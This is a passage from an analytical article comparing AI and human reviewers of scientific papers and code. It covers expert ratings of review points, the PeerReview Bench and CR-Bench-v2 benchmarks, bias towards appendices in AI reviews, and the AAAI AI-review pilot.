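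The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each could read the manuscript, supplementary files, figures and the authors' code, and could run programs and search the web. The prompt limited each review to five points, starting with the most significant, and excluded minor issues. It allowed an empty review, but the shortest AI review contained two points.

The scientists rated each point for correctness, then significance, then evidence. They marked a point as incorrect if they had any doubt about its main claim or found the claim unclear. Significance ran from 0 (better left out) through 1 (marginally significant) to 2 (significant). The instructions gave typos, matters of style, and advice to try another journal as examples of a 1.

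This scale separates trivial points from useful ones better than it separates useful points from decisive ones. A typo scores 1, but a missing error bar and a flaw that invalidates the whole paper can both score 2. The journals also later published all 82 papers, so the manuscripts probably contained few flaws that should have stopped publication.

The scientists knew which reviews came from AI, which may have influenced their ratings in either direction. The models may also have had an unfair advantage, because some of the papers had been public for years and could have been in their training data. The models' search tool blocked the publishers' websites, but one AI review still cited the published version of the paper it was reviewing.

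### Less often correct, more often important

Each scientist also picked the best and worst human reviews of each paper, which gives two human standards for comparison. The averages in the table weight every paper equally.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct points (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passes all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
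| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

A point passed all three tests if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence. GPT-5.2's points passed all three more often than those of the top-rated human (p = 0.009). The other two models also led the top-rated human, but by margins small enough to be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human on this measure, but their differences from that human on correctness alone could be due to chance.

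The next table shows how the points failed. It gives shares of all ratings, so the 27 papers that two scientists rated count twice.

| Rating | Top-rated human | Lowest-rated human | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or unclear | 6% | 14% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| Correct, not significant | 15% | 28% | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| Correct, marginally significant | 29% | 25% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
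| Correct and significant | 50% | 33% | 59% | 55% | 54% |

GPT-5.2 made false or unclear points about twice as often as the top-rated human, but it made far fewer trivial ones (28% compared with 44%). Evidence had almost no effect on the result, because 259 of GPT-5.2's 260 significant points also had enough evidence.

Rating significance only for correct points avoids rewarding false, alarming claims, but it also leaves false points out of the average for significance. A reviewer who makes bold claims gets 2 for each correct one and loses nothing on this measure for the false ones.

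GPT-5.2's lead would shrink if false points counted as 0 instead of being left out of the average. Across all ratings, its average would fall from 1.60 to 1.39 and the top-rated human's from 1.38 to 1.29, narrowing the gap from 0.22 to 0.10.

### What the five-point limit does to the comparison

The human reviewers had no limit on the number of points. Based on the totals, the top-rated human reviews averaged about ten points, five of which passed all three tests. GPT-5.2 averaged about four points, of which two to three passed. The top-rated human reviews therefore contained about twice as many points that passed, but also many more that failed at least one test.

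Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. It restricts how many important problems they can report, but leaving out weaker points also raises the share that pass. If the human reviewer had kept only the five good points out of ten, the share would have doubled to 100% without any new insight. No reviewer could choose that well in practice, but only the models were instructed to choose. Giving each paper equal weight stops long reviews from dominating the average, but it doesn't remove this difference in instructions.

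The limit may not explain all of the AI reviewers' advantage. In a later test, Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 points instead of five. It made about twice as many as before, and the share that passed stayed at around 95%. However, a lenient judge model, rather than scientists, rated those points.

The scientists rated AI less favourably on whole reviews than on single points. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases, compared with 30% to 32% for the other two models. A complete review can earn credit for covering more problems, which would explain why GPT-5.2 did worse on whole reviews.

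### Overlap and the points only AI raised

A second reviewer is most useful if they find something important that the first one missed. To measure this, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs of points, some from the same review and some from different reviews. Two points matched if they were the same criticism of the same part of the paper. If one reviewer said that a figure lacked error bars and another said that its colours were hard to distinguish, the points shared a target but didn't match.

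Human reviewers of the same paper mostly raised different problems, with only 25.8% of one reviewer's points appearing in another's review. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, so replacing one human with one model would change this overlap very little.

Replacing all of them would have a larger effect, because the models resembled each other. Points from two different models matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two humans. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. Two shared points make up 2 of 16 possible pairs when each reviewer makes four points, but only 2 of 100 when each makes ten. Length doesn't explain the whole gap, because the totals imply an average of nearly four matching pairs between two AI reviews, even though each review had only about four points.

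*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a similar "hivemind effect" in AI reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a problem is important, since the models may have similar biases and overlook the same problems.

Together, three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers commented on, but made only 46.3% of the humans' criticisms. They made 59.2% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests, which suggests that the models were more likely to make the humans' important points than their trivial ones.

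Of the AI points, 26.0% had no match in any human review. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, warns against treating such points as errors, since the human reviews may be incomplete. The ratings support this, as the scientists judged 81.8% of the unmatched points correct, about the same share as for the matched points. The unmatched points were somewhat less important, with 57.6% of the correct ones rated significant, compared with 63.5% of the matched ones. Even so, 48.1% passed all three tests, about the same share as for the top-rated human reviewers.

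One of these points could have changed the decision about a paper. The paper described a wireless health-monitoring patch that took 800 measurements a second, but Gemini 3.0 Pro opened the paper's code and found a half-second delay in the main loop, which limited the patch to about two measurements a second. The scientist who checked this point wrote that the paper's core data were wrong if the code was right, and that a human reviewer would not have opened the code.

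### Misjudged severity

Kim and colleagues sorted 260 optional free-text comments from the scientists about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 types. The most common complaints were that the AI reviewers did not know what is normal in the field (54 comments) and that their demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46). Another 37 comments were about reviewers claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it. Sixteen were about outright nitpicking, and 9 were about small mismatches between a paper and its code that the AI had exaggerated.

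Excluding the claims about missing content, these groups make up almost half of all comments on weaknesses. In most of these cases, the reviewer noticed something real but overstated its importance. Checking whether the points were correct would not have caught this mistake.

In one case, GPT-5.2 reviewed a particle-physics paper from CERN and objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the analysis, because the authors hadn't published certain values they had taken from simulations and fixed in advance. The expert agreed that the values were missing but considered the objection irrelevant to this paper, because teams at CERN keep this material internal and publish it only in exceptional cases. The same objection could have been reasonable in another field.

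A reviewer who doesn't know a field's norms can still be right to question them. In the group of comments about ignorance of norms, one expert conceded that a practice the AI had criticised was "unfortunately, still common" in physics. Another defended a machine-learning paper partly on the grounds that researchers in the field no longer care much about statistical rigour. Experts can say whether a problem would normally count against a paper in their field, but an outsider deciding whether to rely on the result may need a stricter standard.

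It can be hard to tell whether the AI or the expert has misjudged the severity of a problem. For example, an ecology paper used statistical models to project changes in biodiversity around the world, including species losses of up to 89%. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the factors behind the projections explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. The expert replied that the AI didn't understand how hard ecology is and that 36% was impressive. The best model's 36% may be impressive, but the expert didn't address the 5% or whether such models can support a global projection.

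Some of the criticisms grouped as harsh demands may have been important, but authors could do little about them. For example, a brain-imaging study used maps of gene activity from healthy people to explain abnormalities in patients. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised this, and the expert rated the criticism accurate but not constructive, since the authors had no realistic way to fix the problem. The same expert praised Gemini 3.0 Pro for a more specific version of the same criticism, which was that healthy adult brains are an especially poor guide to autism and ADHD because these conditions begin early in life. The expert thought patient data for just those two conditions would have strengthened the study considerably.

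Nitpicking was far more common than the 16 comments about it suggest. Comments were optional, and the scientists rated about a third of the AI reviewers' correct points as less than significant. The prompt asked for major issues only, which may have made the nitpicking worse. In one review, GPT-5.2 wrote a full criticism of what seems to have been a typo in a caption (1000 instead of 100), and the expert replied that pointing out the typo would have been enough.

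The scientists rated how much each point mattered, not how much the reviewer had said it mattered, so the ratings can't show how often either group exaggerated. The higher share of trivial points in human reviews therefore doesn't mean that humans were worse at judging severity, because a reviewer can mention a typo and correctly treat it as minor.

### PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, an automatic benchmark that uses 78 of the 82 papers. They left out the other four because no point in those papers' human reviews passed all three tests.

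The reference list for each paper contains the human points that passed, ten on average. Recall is the share of these that the AI reviewer also raises. A point made by several humans appears several times in the list, so it counts for more. Precision is the share of the AI reviewer's points that pass the three tests according to a judge model, which can open the paper and its code. An AI point that no human raised can therefore count towards precision but not recall.

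| Reviewer | Points per paper | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, up to 5 points | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4, up to 15 points | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, up to 5 points | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% |
| OpenAIReview (Claude Opus 4.7), no limit | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, up to 5 points | 4.6 | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% |
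| Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 5 points | 3.3 | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% |

With a limit of five points per paper, GPT-5.4 had the highest precision of the 12 models in the main comparison but low recall. It made three or four, and the judge model accepted nearly all of them. An author could read such a review in a few minutes and waste little time. But the review would omit almost three-quarters of the important problems that human reviewers found, so an editor couldn't assume that the parts of a paper it didn't criticize were sound.

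Some of these omissions were unavoidable, because a critique limited to five points can rarely cover a list of ten. Raising the limit to 15 increased GPT-5.4's recall from 26.6% to 42.3% without reducing its precision. But GPT-5.4 had not used all five points under the original limit, so the limit wasn't the only reason for its low recall.

Making more points doesn't necessarily cover more of what matters. OpenAIReview, a public reviewing service, used Claude Opus 4.7 and made almost 19 points per paper. It found 41.0% of the important points made by humans, while another system using the same model found 39.0% with fewer than five points per paper. The two systems also used different instructions. Still, authors using OpenAIReview would have had to read about four times as many points for a gain of only two percentage points in recall.

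Newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well as the newer Opus 4.7, with an F1 of 50.9%. GPT-5.2 had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (47.4% against 41.4%), and Gemini 3.0 Pro had almost twice the F1 of Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.1% against 22.6%).

Neither precision nor recall measures whether a reviewer describes a problem's severity correctly. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on papers with planted errors, treats recall as necessary but not sufficient. It argues that a useful review also puts the most consequential issues first and gets their severity right.

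The precision figures also depend on a judge model whose standard for significance is looser than the scientists'. Its instructions count any criticism that would genuinely help the paper as significant, and treat only trivial typos and pure matters of style as marginal. The difference was much larger for some reviewers than for others:

| Reviewer | Passes all three tests, according to scientists | Precision on PeerReview Bench |
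|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The order is the same, but the spread has grown from about ten percentage points to more than 35. PeerReview Bench may therefore be a reasonable guide to which reviewer is more precise, but not to how many of a reviewer's points an expert would find worthwhile. GPT-5.4's 93.8% should not be compared with the top-rated human's 48.2%.

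Kim and colleagues tested three models as possible judges on 908 points that two scientists had rated. The models matched a scientist's rating of significance almost as often as a second scientist did, but they agreed with one another much more often. A panel of such judges could therefore be unanimous and still differ from the scientists.

Kim and colleagues examined the mistakes of one judge, GPT-5.4, and found that it was more lenient towards AI reviewers. It wrongly accepted 13 points that both scientists had rejected, and 10 of these came from AI, although AI wrote only 340 of the 908 points. Most of the 41 correct points it rejected came from humans. It tended to favour points written in precise technical language over informally worded ones.

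GPT-5.4 misjudged severity in the same way as the AI reviewers. One AI reviewer objected that a battery paper reported efficiencies above 100%. GPT-5.4 rated this objection as significant because efficiency was one of the paper's main results. Both scientists rated it as not significant because values slightly above 100% are a well-known measurement artefact in that field.

GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake with the wireless patch. It rejected the criticism because the experiments might have used different code, while both scientists judged the criticism correct, significant and well supported. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, this criticism would have lowered the AI reviewer's precision. It would not have raised the reviewer's recall, because no human reviewer had found the problem.

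## Which parts of a paper AI reviews criticise

Expert ratings of single points are slow to collect, so some researchers instead have an AI model label the topic or part of the paper each point concerns, then use the labels to compare human and AI reviews. This can cover thousands of reviews, but the labels don't show whether a point is correct or important.

### Criticism drawn from the appendix

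Machine-learning conference papers usually have a main text with a page limit, followed by an appendix without one. Authors use the appendix for proofs, experimental settings and extra results. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (November 2026), Ghosh, Saim and Jiang measured how much of the criticism in AI reviews is about the appendix, using 2,000 papers.

The AI reviews covered 200 papers from each of four recent conferences (ACL, EMNLP and COLM in 2026, and ICLR 2027), all with appendices of at least 15 pages. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed the papers without web access. Like a prompt a busy reviewer might write, the prompt only named the conference and asked for a review in its style. It didn't limit the number of points or ask for the most important ones.

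Each model then received the paper again with its own review and labelled each point with up to two sections it came from, or none if the point was general. Ghosh and colleagues counted a point as appendix-related if any of its supporting evidence came from the appendix.

Ghosh and colleagues took the human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024, before reviewers' use of AI was likely to affect the comparison much. They picked one review at random for each of 800 papers with appendices of at least ten pages, and used GPT-6.1 Sol to trace the points in the reviews to parts of the paper.

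| Evidence for the point | AI reviews, ICLR 2027 (average of four models) | Human reviews, ICLR 2021 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of it from the appendix | 62.0% | 8.4% |
| Appendix only | 14.2% | 4.4% |
| Appendix and main text together | 47.8% | 4.0% |

AI reviews seem to have started drawing heavily on the appendix only recently. In reviews by the older GPT-5, less than 30% of points related to the appendix, compared with around 60% to 70% for the two GPT-6 models. The way the model receives the paper doesn't explain the change. On 100 ICLR papers, GPT-6 Astra's share stayed above 50% whether it received a PDF or plain text, and whether it ran in the chat interface or in the coding tool Codex.

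Human reviews have started to change too. The share of points about the appendix fell from 10.5% in 2020 reviews to 6.1% in 2024. It then rose to 11.3% in 2025, in the first ICLR reviews after GPT-5's release, and to 27.6% in the reviews posted for ICLR 2027, shortly after GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are copying points from AI tools. If unaided reviewers still drew 8.4% of their points from the appendix and AI models drew 62%, AI would have to supply a little over a third of the points in the latest reviews to produce the 27.6% share.

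That is plausible. A detection tool flagged about a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Bans don't stop everyone, either. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers at another large conference, ICML 2026, and 22.5% of those barred from using AI models said they had used one anyway. But Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the timing alone doesn't prove the cause. The ICLR 2027 papers they studied also had to have longer appendices than the papers from 2021 to 2024, which could account for some of the rise.

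### Location as a sign of triviality

About three-quarters of the AI points counted as appendix-related also drew on the main text, which is one reason not to read the 62% as the share of AI criticism that is trivial. For points based only on the appendix, the gap between AI and human reviews shrinks from sevenfold to threefold.

One AI review objected that an equation in the main text multiplied a term by T, while the appendix gave that term a weight of 1.0 without explaining the discrepancy. The objection counts as appendix-related, but it concerns whether the authors tested the method they describe. The mismatch could be a notation error, or the results could come from a different method.

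The length of the appendices also matters. With a main text of ten pages, even the shortest appendix in the AI sample would make up 60% of the paper, excluding references. A reviewer who spread criticism evenly over the pages would therefore end up close to the models' 62%. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' interpretation that the models weigh every line equally, while humans give the main text priority. The share would probably be lower for papers with short appendices.

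An appendix can also contain the fault that sinks a paper. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, quote a notice withdrawing a paper because of a flaw in its Lemma 9, and authors with a page limit often move the proofs of such lemmas to the appendix. Ghosh and colleagues agree that an error in an appendix table is still an error, and that a reviewer who finds it improves the paper. They did not measure whether any of the points were correct or useful. (They mention that their interest in the question began when their own submissions received reviews dominated by appendix details.)

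They did examine what the appendix-related points were about, by having GPT-6.1 Sol assign each to one category.

| Subject of appendix-related points | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 54.0% | 35.7% |
| Analysis | 25.2% | 13.5% |
| Results | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Tables and figures | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Presentation | 2.1% | 32.2% |
| Core idea | 1.4% | 1.7% |

In Ghosh and colleagues' table, almost none of the criticisms of appendices concern the paper's core contribution, whether they come from AI models or humans. This gives little support to their conclusion that AI models, unlike humans, rarely engage with the core contribution when they criticise the appendix. The big difference is in presentation, where humans often complained that authors had moved essential material out of the main text. If presentation points are excluded, methodology makes up 55% of the remaining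 AI points and 53% of the remaining human ones.

The better evidence for Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion comes from reading the reviews. Human reviewers tended to pursue one methodological problem in depth. The AI reviews listed small mismatches between the main text and the appendix, and kept asking for repeated runs, significance tests and confidence intervals. Ghosh and colleagues consider these requests peripheral, though often valid. Some will be peripheral, since a significance test adds little when a new method wins by a wide margin. But when the margin is small, leaving the test out can undermine the main claim.

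It may be more worrying that the AI reviews almost never criticised the opening pages, where authors frame the problem and argue that it matters. Human reviewers concentrated on the first five pages, though the human figures for individual pages come only from the 159 reviews with an appendix-related point and may not be typical. Still, if a review never questions the framing, an editor won't learn from it that the paper addresses an unimportant problem.

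### Novelty, clarity and reproducibility

Studies that sort criticism by topic also suggest that AI reviews neglect some of the larger questions. Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, compared reviews by eight models with the meta-reviews of almost 700 rejected ICLR papers. In a meta-review, a senior reviewer summarises the points behind the decision, so meta-reviews are a better guide than ordinary reviews to which criticisms matter.

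The models often praised novelty but rarely criticised it. Measured against the meta-reviews, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 0.12 on whether to raise a weakness in novelty, compared with 0.95 for validity (the soundness and completeness of the work). This is a serious gap, because a lack of novelty can be enough to reject a paper. The information available to the models may partly explain it, since judging novelty requires knowledge of earlier research.

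Later studies used different models and sorted the points in other ways. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 ICLR 2026 papers and grouped points with similar wording. Teo and colleagues used newer models and their own review system to repeat the analysis by Shin and colleagues.

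| Study | AI reviews criticise more | Human reviews criticise more |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Validity | Novelty |
| Teo and colleagues | Validity | Novelty, clarity |
| Li and colleagues | Reproducibility | Clarity |
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez | Missing comparisons with existing methods | Computational cost |

The studies agree that AI reviews concentrate on technical matters but disagree about novelty. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez list novelty and clarity among the concerns that both humans and models frequently raised. They used newer models and compared the models' reviews with ordinary reviews instead of meta-reviews. The human reviews came from ICLR 2026, so some were probably AI-generated, which would make the two groups look more alike.

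Several of the models that Li and colleagues tested devoted 8 to 13 percentage points more of their criticism to reproducibility than humans did. The prompt may partly explain this difference, because it listed reproducibility among six dimensions for every model to assess.

Differences between models can be as large as those between models and people. Teo and colleagues calculated how far each model's mix of criticisms was from the human mix, where 0 means identical. For aspects such as novelty and clarity, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.09, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.49, slightly further from humans than the much older GPT-4o mini (0.44). *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models differed in which parts of a paper their reviews referred to. Its 11,000 AI reviews, from five models, often missed weaknesses that human reviewers had noted.

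An AI review can match the human mix of topics without raising what matters. Many human remarks on clarity are nitpicks, and an AI review that left them out would match that mix less closely but might be more useful. The gap on novelty deserves more weight than the gap on clarity, because Shin and colleagues took their human points from explanations of actual decisions.

### The AAAI pilot

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers under review at the AAAI conference in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Authors and reviewers could judge the AI reviews while the papers were still awaiting a decision. GPT-5 examined a paper in five stages: its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised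 it. It could run code and search for related work, and it gave no scores or recommendations.

Participants returned 5,834 questionnaires, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. They rated statements about a review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In the table, a positive number means that the AI reviews did better on average than the human ones.

| Statement about the review | Difference |
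|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made suggestions that were wrong or unhelpful | −0.11 |
| Made technical errors | −0.22 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | −0.38 |

The AI reviews did worse on overemphasising minor issues than on any other measure, including errors. Overall, 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. The survey was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from AI, so strong opinions for or against AI may have influenced the answers.

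Among reviewers and committee members, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. About half (49.4%) thought it had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 46.6% thought it had found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching. Perhaps so few evaluations changed because the new concerns didn't matter to the decision, or because some reviewers trusted their own opinion. The survey can't separate these two explanations.

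In the 320 written comments, complaints about nitpicking and excessive length were closely connected. Long reviews made extra work for authors and other reviewers, who had to find the important points themselves. One author thought the AI had raised almost all the necessary concerns but sometimes produced an exhaustive checklist without judging which issues most affected the paper's contribution. Biswas and colleagues expect tighter output limits to solve the length problem easily, but they describe judging the significance of issues as an area of ongoing research.

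They also tested the system on planted errors. GPT-5.4 inserted 783 errors, one per copy, into copies of 120 accepted papers, and a judge model checked whether the review of each copy identified the error. The full system found 63.9% of the errors, while reviews written from a single prompt found 42.9%.

The system detected errors of correctness most often (76.4%) and errors of significance least often (44.8%). The latter include errors in how a paper relates to earlier research. The stage devoted to significance had found 53.2% of the significance errors, so the system left some that it had found out of the final review. Those omissions come from how it selects what to include, so better detection wouldn't fix them.

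Many of the planted errors may not have deserved a place in a review. Two people independently checked a random sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were worth raising and 9 were too minor to mention, but disagreed about the other four. They agreed that only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors were worth raising. If the errors the system missed were mostly minor, it found more than 63.9% of the serious ones, but if minor errors were easier to spot, it found less than that. The test also measured only recall, so a review could score well and still have the length and nitpicking that survey respondents complained about.

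### Why experts can still prefer AI points

Experts who rated reviews of *Nature*-family papers judged correct AI points significant more often than correct points from the top-rated human reviewers. This result and the complaints about nitpicking can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because the studies differ in several ways.

The models in the expert study are all older than the four main models in the appendix study. The appendix-related share more than doubled between GPT-5 and the GPT-6 models, so the expert ratings may apply to reviewers that behaved differently from those in the appendix study. This difference can't explain the AAAI complaints, though, because the AAAI system used GPT-5.

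The five-point limit in the expert study probably matters more, because the models in the appendix study and the AAAI pilot had no such limit. If an AI review makes five important points and 15 small ones, its readers could fairly say that it overemphasises minor issues, while experts who saw only the five important points would rate it highly. But the limit would have this effect only if the model could tell which points were important, and the experts' comments about exaggerated severity show that it often couldn't.

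With the five-point limit, the AI reviewers also covered many of the same parts of the paper as human reviewers. Kim and colleagues report that one AI reviewer addressed 64.2% of the parts that a human reviewer had criticised, compared with 43.8% for a second human. Nobody has reported whether a similar limit would reduce the share of newer models' criticisms that relate to the appendix.

The studies also measure different things, so the same behaviour can count for a reviewer in one study and against it in another. In the study by Kim and colleagues, experts commenting on the AI reviewers' strengths most often praised statistical and methodological rigour (45 of 132 comments), followed by the inspection of source code (28). One expert was impressed that an AI reviewer had compared a paper's equations with its code, a check the expert rarely made because it took so long. Ghosh and colleagues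 consider similar cross-checking peripheral. A request for confidence intervals on a result in an appendix would raise the share of criticisms related to appendices, but an expert could still give it the top rating for significance.

Another difference is that the other studies used papers from AI conferences instead of *Nature*-family journals. To find out how much each difference contributes, experts would have to rate points from current models on the same papers, with and without a length limit.

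## Tests with known flaws

In a known-flaw test, researchers give a critic a piece of work with a flaw they know to be important, without mentioning the flaw, and check whether the critique reports it. The test therefore counts a missed flaw, whereas ratings of comments and records of what authors changed leave out flaws that nobody raised. If the leak of private files were the known flaw in the invented example, critic A would score 100% and critic B 0%, however many unclear names B reported.

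A test can use a natural flaw that somebody documented later. Researchers can also plant a flaw, as OpenAI did to train its critic and the AAAI organisers did to test their review system.

### From a bug fix back to the review

*CR-Bench-v2*, which researchers at the software company Nutanix published in November 2026, uses natural bugs. They come from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects, each paired with the code change that fixed the bug. A reviewer would have needed to catch the bug when it entered the code, so the researchers worked backwards from the fix:

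1. Claude Opus 4.5 read each report and its fix, and kept only bugs that a more careful review of an earlier change might have prevented.
2. A standard tool called git blame showed which earlier changes had last touched the lines that the fix altered. GitHub's records linked those changes to pull requests.
3. The researchers dropped every bug that led to no pull request or to more than one.
4. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a short description of each remaining bug, to serve as the reference answer, and labelled its severity.

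This left 584 bugs. The published results use 174 of them, all from a part of SWE-bench that people had checked. Of these, 56 are high severity, meaning that a core function is broken or the software is unusable in common situations. Another 105 are medium severity (a partial malfunction), and 13 are low severity (cosmetic problems and rare cases).

One bug comes from Django, a tool for building websites. Deleting a database index could crash the program if the same columns also had to hold unique values, because the code was written to handle one matching rule and found two. An AI comment on the pull request warned instead that the code might not run on very old versions of Python, and a developer labelled that comment as noise.

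Judge models sort every comment into hits (it reports the labelled bug), valid suggestions and noise. Two scores follow:

known-defect detection rate = cases with at least one hit / all cases

usefulness rate = (hits + valid suggestions) / all comments

The table shows averages over three judge models. In the self-reflection set-up, the model rereads its own review, looks for bugs it missed and writes a revised list.

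| Reviewer | Bugs detected, one pass | Bugs detected, self-reflection | Useful comments, one pass | Useful comments, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 69.0% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist (as sold) | 8.1% | – | 78.0% | – |

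The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, reported only about 14 of the 174 bugs, though 78.0% of its comments were useful. A team that chose a tool by its usefulness rate would prefer Gemini Code Assist to GPT-5-mini, which found three to four times as many bugs.

A high usefulness rate can come from nitpicks, because remarks on style count as valid suggestions, or from correct reports of bugs that nobody had labelled. The published scores don't separate the two, so Gemini Code Assist's useful comments could be mostly trivia or mostly real bugs. The judges' instructions also made a high rate more likely, because a comment counted as "noise" only if it felt annoying or unhelpful.

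The usefulness rate depends heavily on the judge. For Gemini Code Assist, it ranged from 58.1% to 98.1% across the three judges, while the detection rate stayed between 7.5% and 8.6%. Rewording the instructions had an even larger effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 77.8% of GPT-5.2's one-pass comments useful with the standard wording, but only 15.4% with a version meant to be more lenient. The detection rate fell only from 29.3% to 26.4%. Judges evidently agree much more easily on whether a comment describes a particular bug than on whether it is worth reading.

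### Detection by severity

With self-reflection, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones, and GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. The two smaller models showed no clear difference between high- and medium-severity bugs. There were only 13 low-severity bugs, too few to support any conclusion. The better models found serious bugs more often, but still missed more than half of them. In CodeReviewBench, by contrast, recall hardly changed with severity, though that benchmark's list contains only problems that developers fixed during the review.

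The scores are also out of date. The systems in *CR-Bench-v2* saw only the changed lines and the pull request's description, and they couldn't run code or search the project. Gemini Code Assist may be an exception, since Google doesn't disclose how it works. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with access to the whole codebase. Its test, CRBugBench, has 1,000 cases from open-source projects and counts a bug as found only if it appears among the reviewer's top five comments. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Less severe bugs were again harder to detect.

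Claude Opus 5 scored 79.6% on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% on bugs found afterwards. The second figure is a better measure of what an AI reviewer would add, since people had already missed those bugs. Scores also fell sharply on another 800 cases from one company's private code, where reviewers more often needed to know how the rest of the project worked.

### Does looking harder add noise?

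An earlier version of the Nutanix benchmark supported a different conclusion about self-reflection. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, March 2026) reported that pressing a model to find more bugs also made it produce more noise. The two versions are easiest to compare for GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, since both report that combination.

| Version | Bugs detected, one pass | Bugs detected, self-reflection | Useful comments, one pass | Useful comments, self-reflection |
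|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 32.8% | 83.6% | 66.1% |
| November | 26.4% | 32.2% | 81.7% | 89.5% |

The gain in detection was almost identical, but the effect on usefulness reversed. By then, the instructions had changed to give the judge the narrower definition of noise, and to give the reviewing model a longer list of things to look for and an order not to repeat itself.

The new definition of noise probably isn't the main reason, because it should also have raised the usefulness of one-pass reviews, which barely changed. In the November data, self-reflection also raised GPT-5.2's usefulness rate with all three judges and all three versions of their instructions. So the revised reviews themselves were probably better than in March, though no experiment has isolated the cause. The trade-off seems to depend on the prompt rather than hold for all critics.

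Neither version shows how self-reflection affects the amount of trivia. In March, only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's one-pass comments reported the labelled bug, so nearly all the comments counted as useful were about something else. A second pass that replaced false points with nitpicks would raise the usefulness rate without helping anyone decide whether to merge the code.

### Finding the place but not the problem

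A critic can point at the right line for the wrong reason. For *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that had introduced security flaws into software such as Firefox. They gave a critic credit only for explaining the cause of the flaw. In one case, part of a program had begun to expect a different kind of index, but one caller still sent the old kind, so the program could open the wrong table. A general warning about out-of-range values at that spot would earn no credit.

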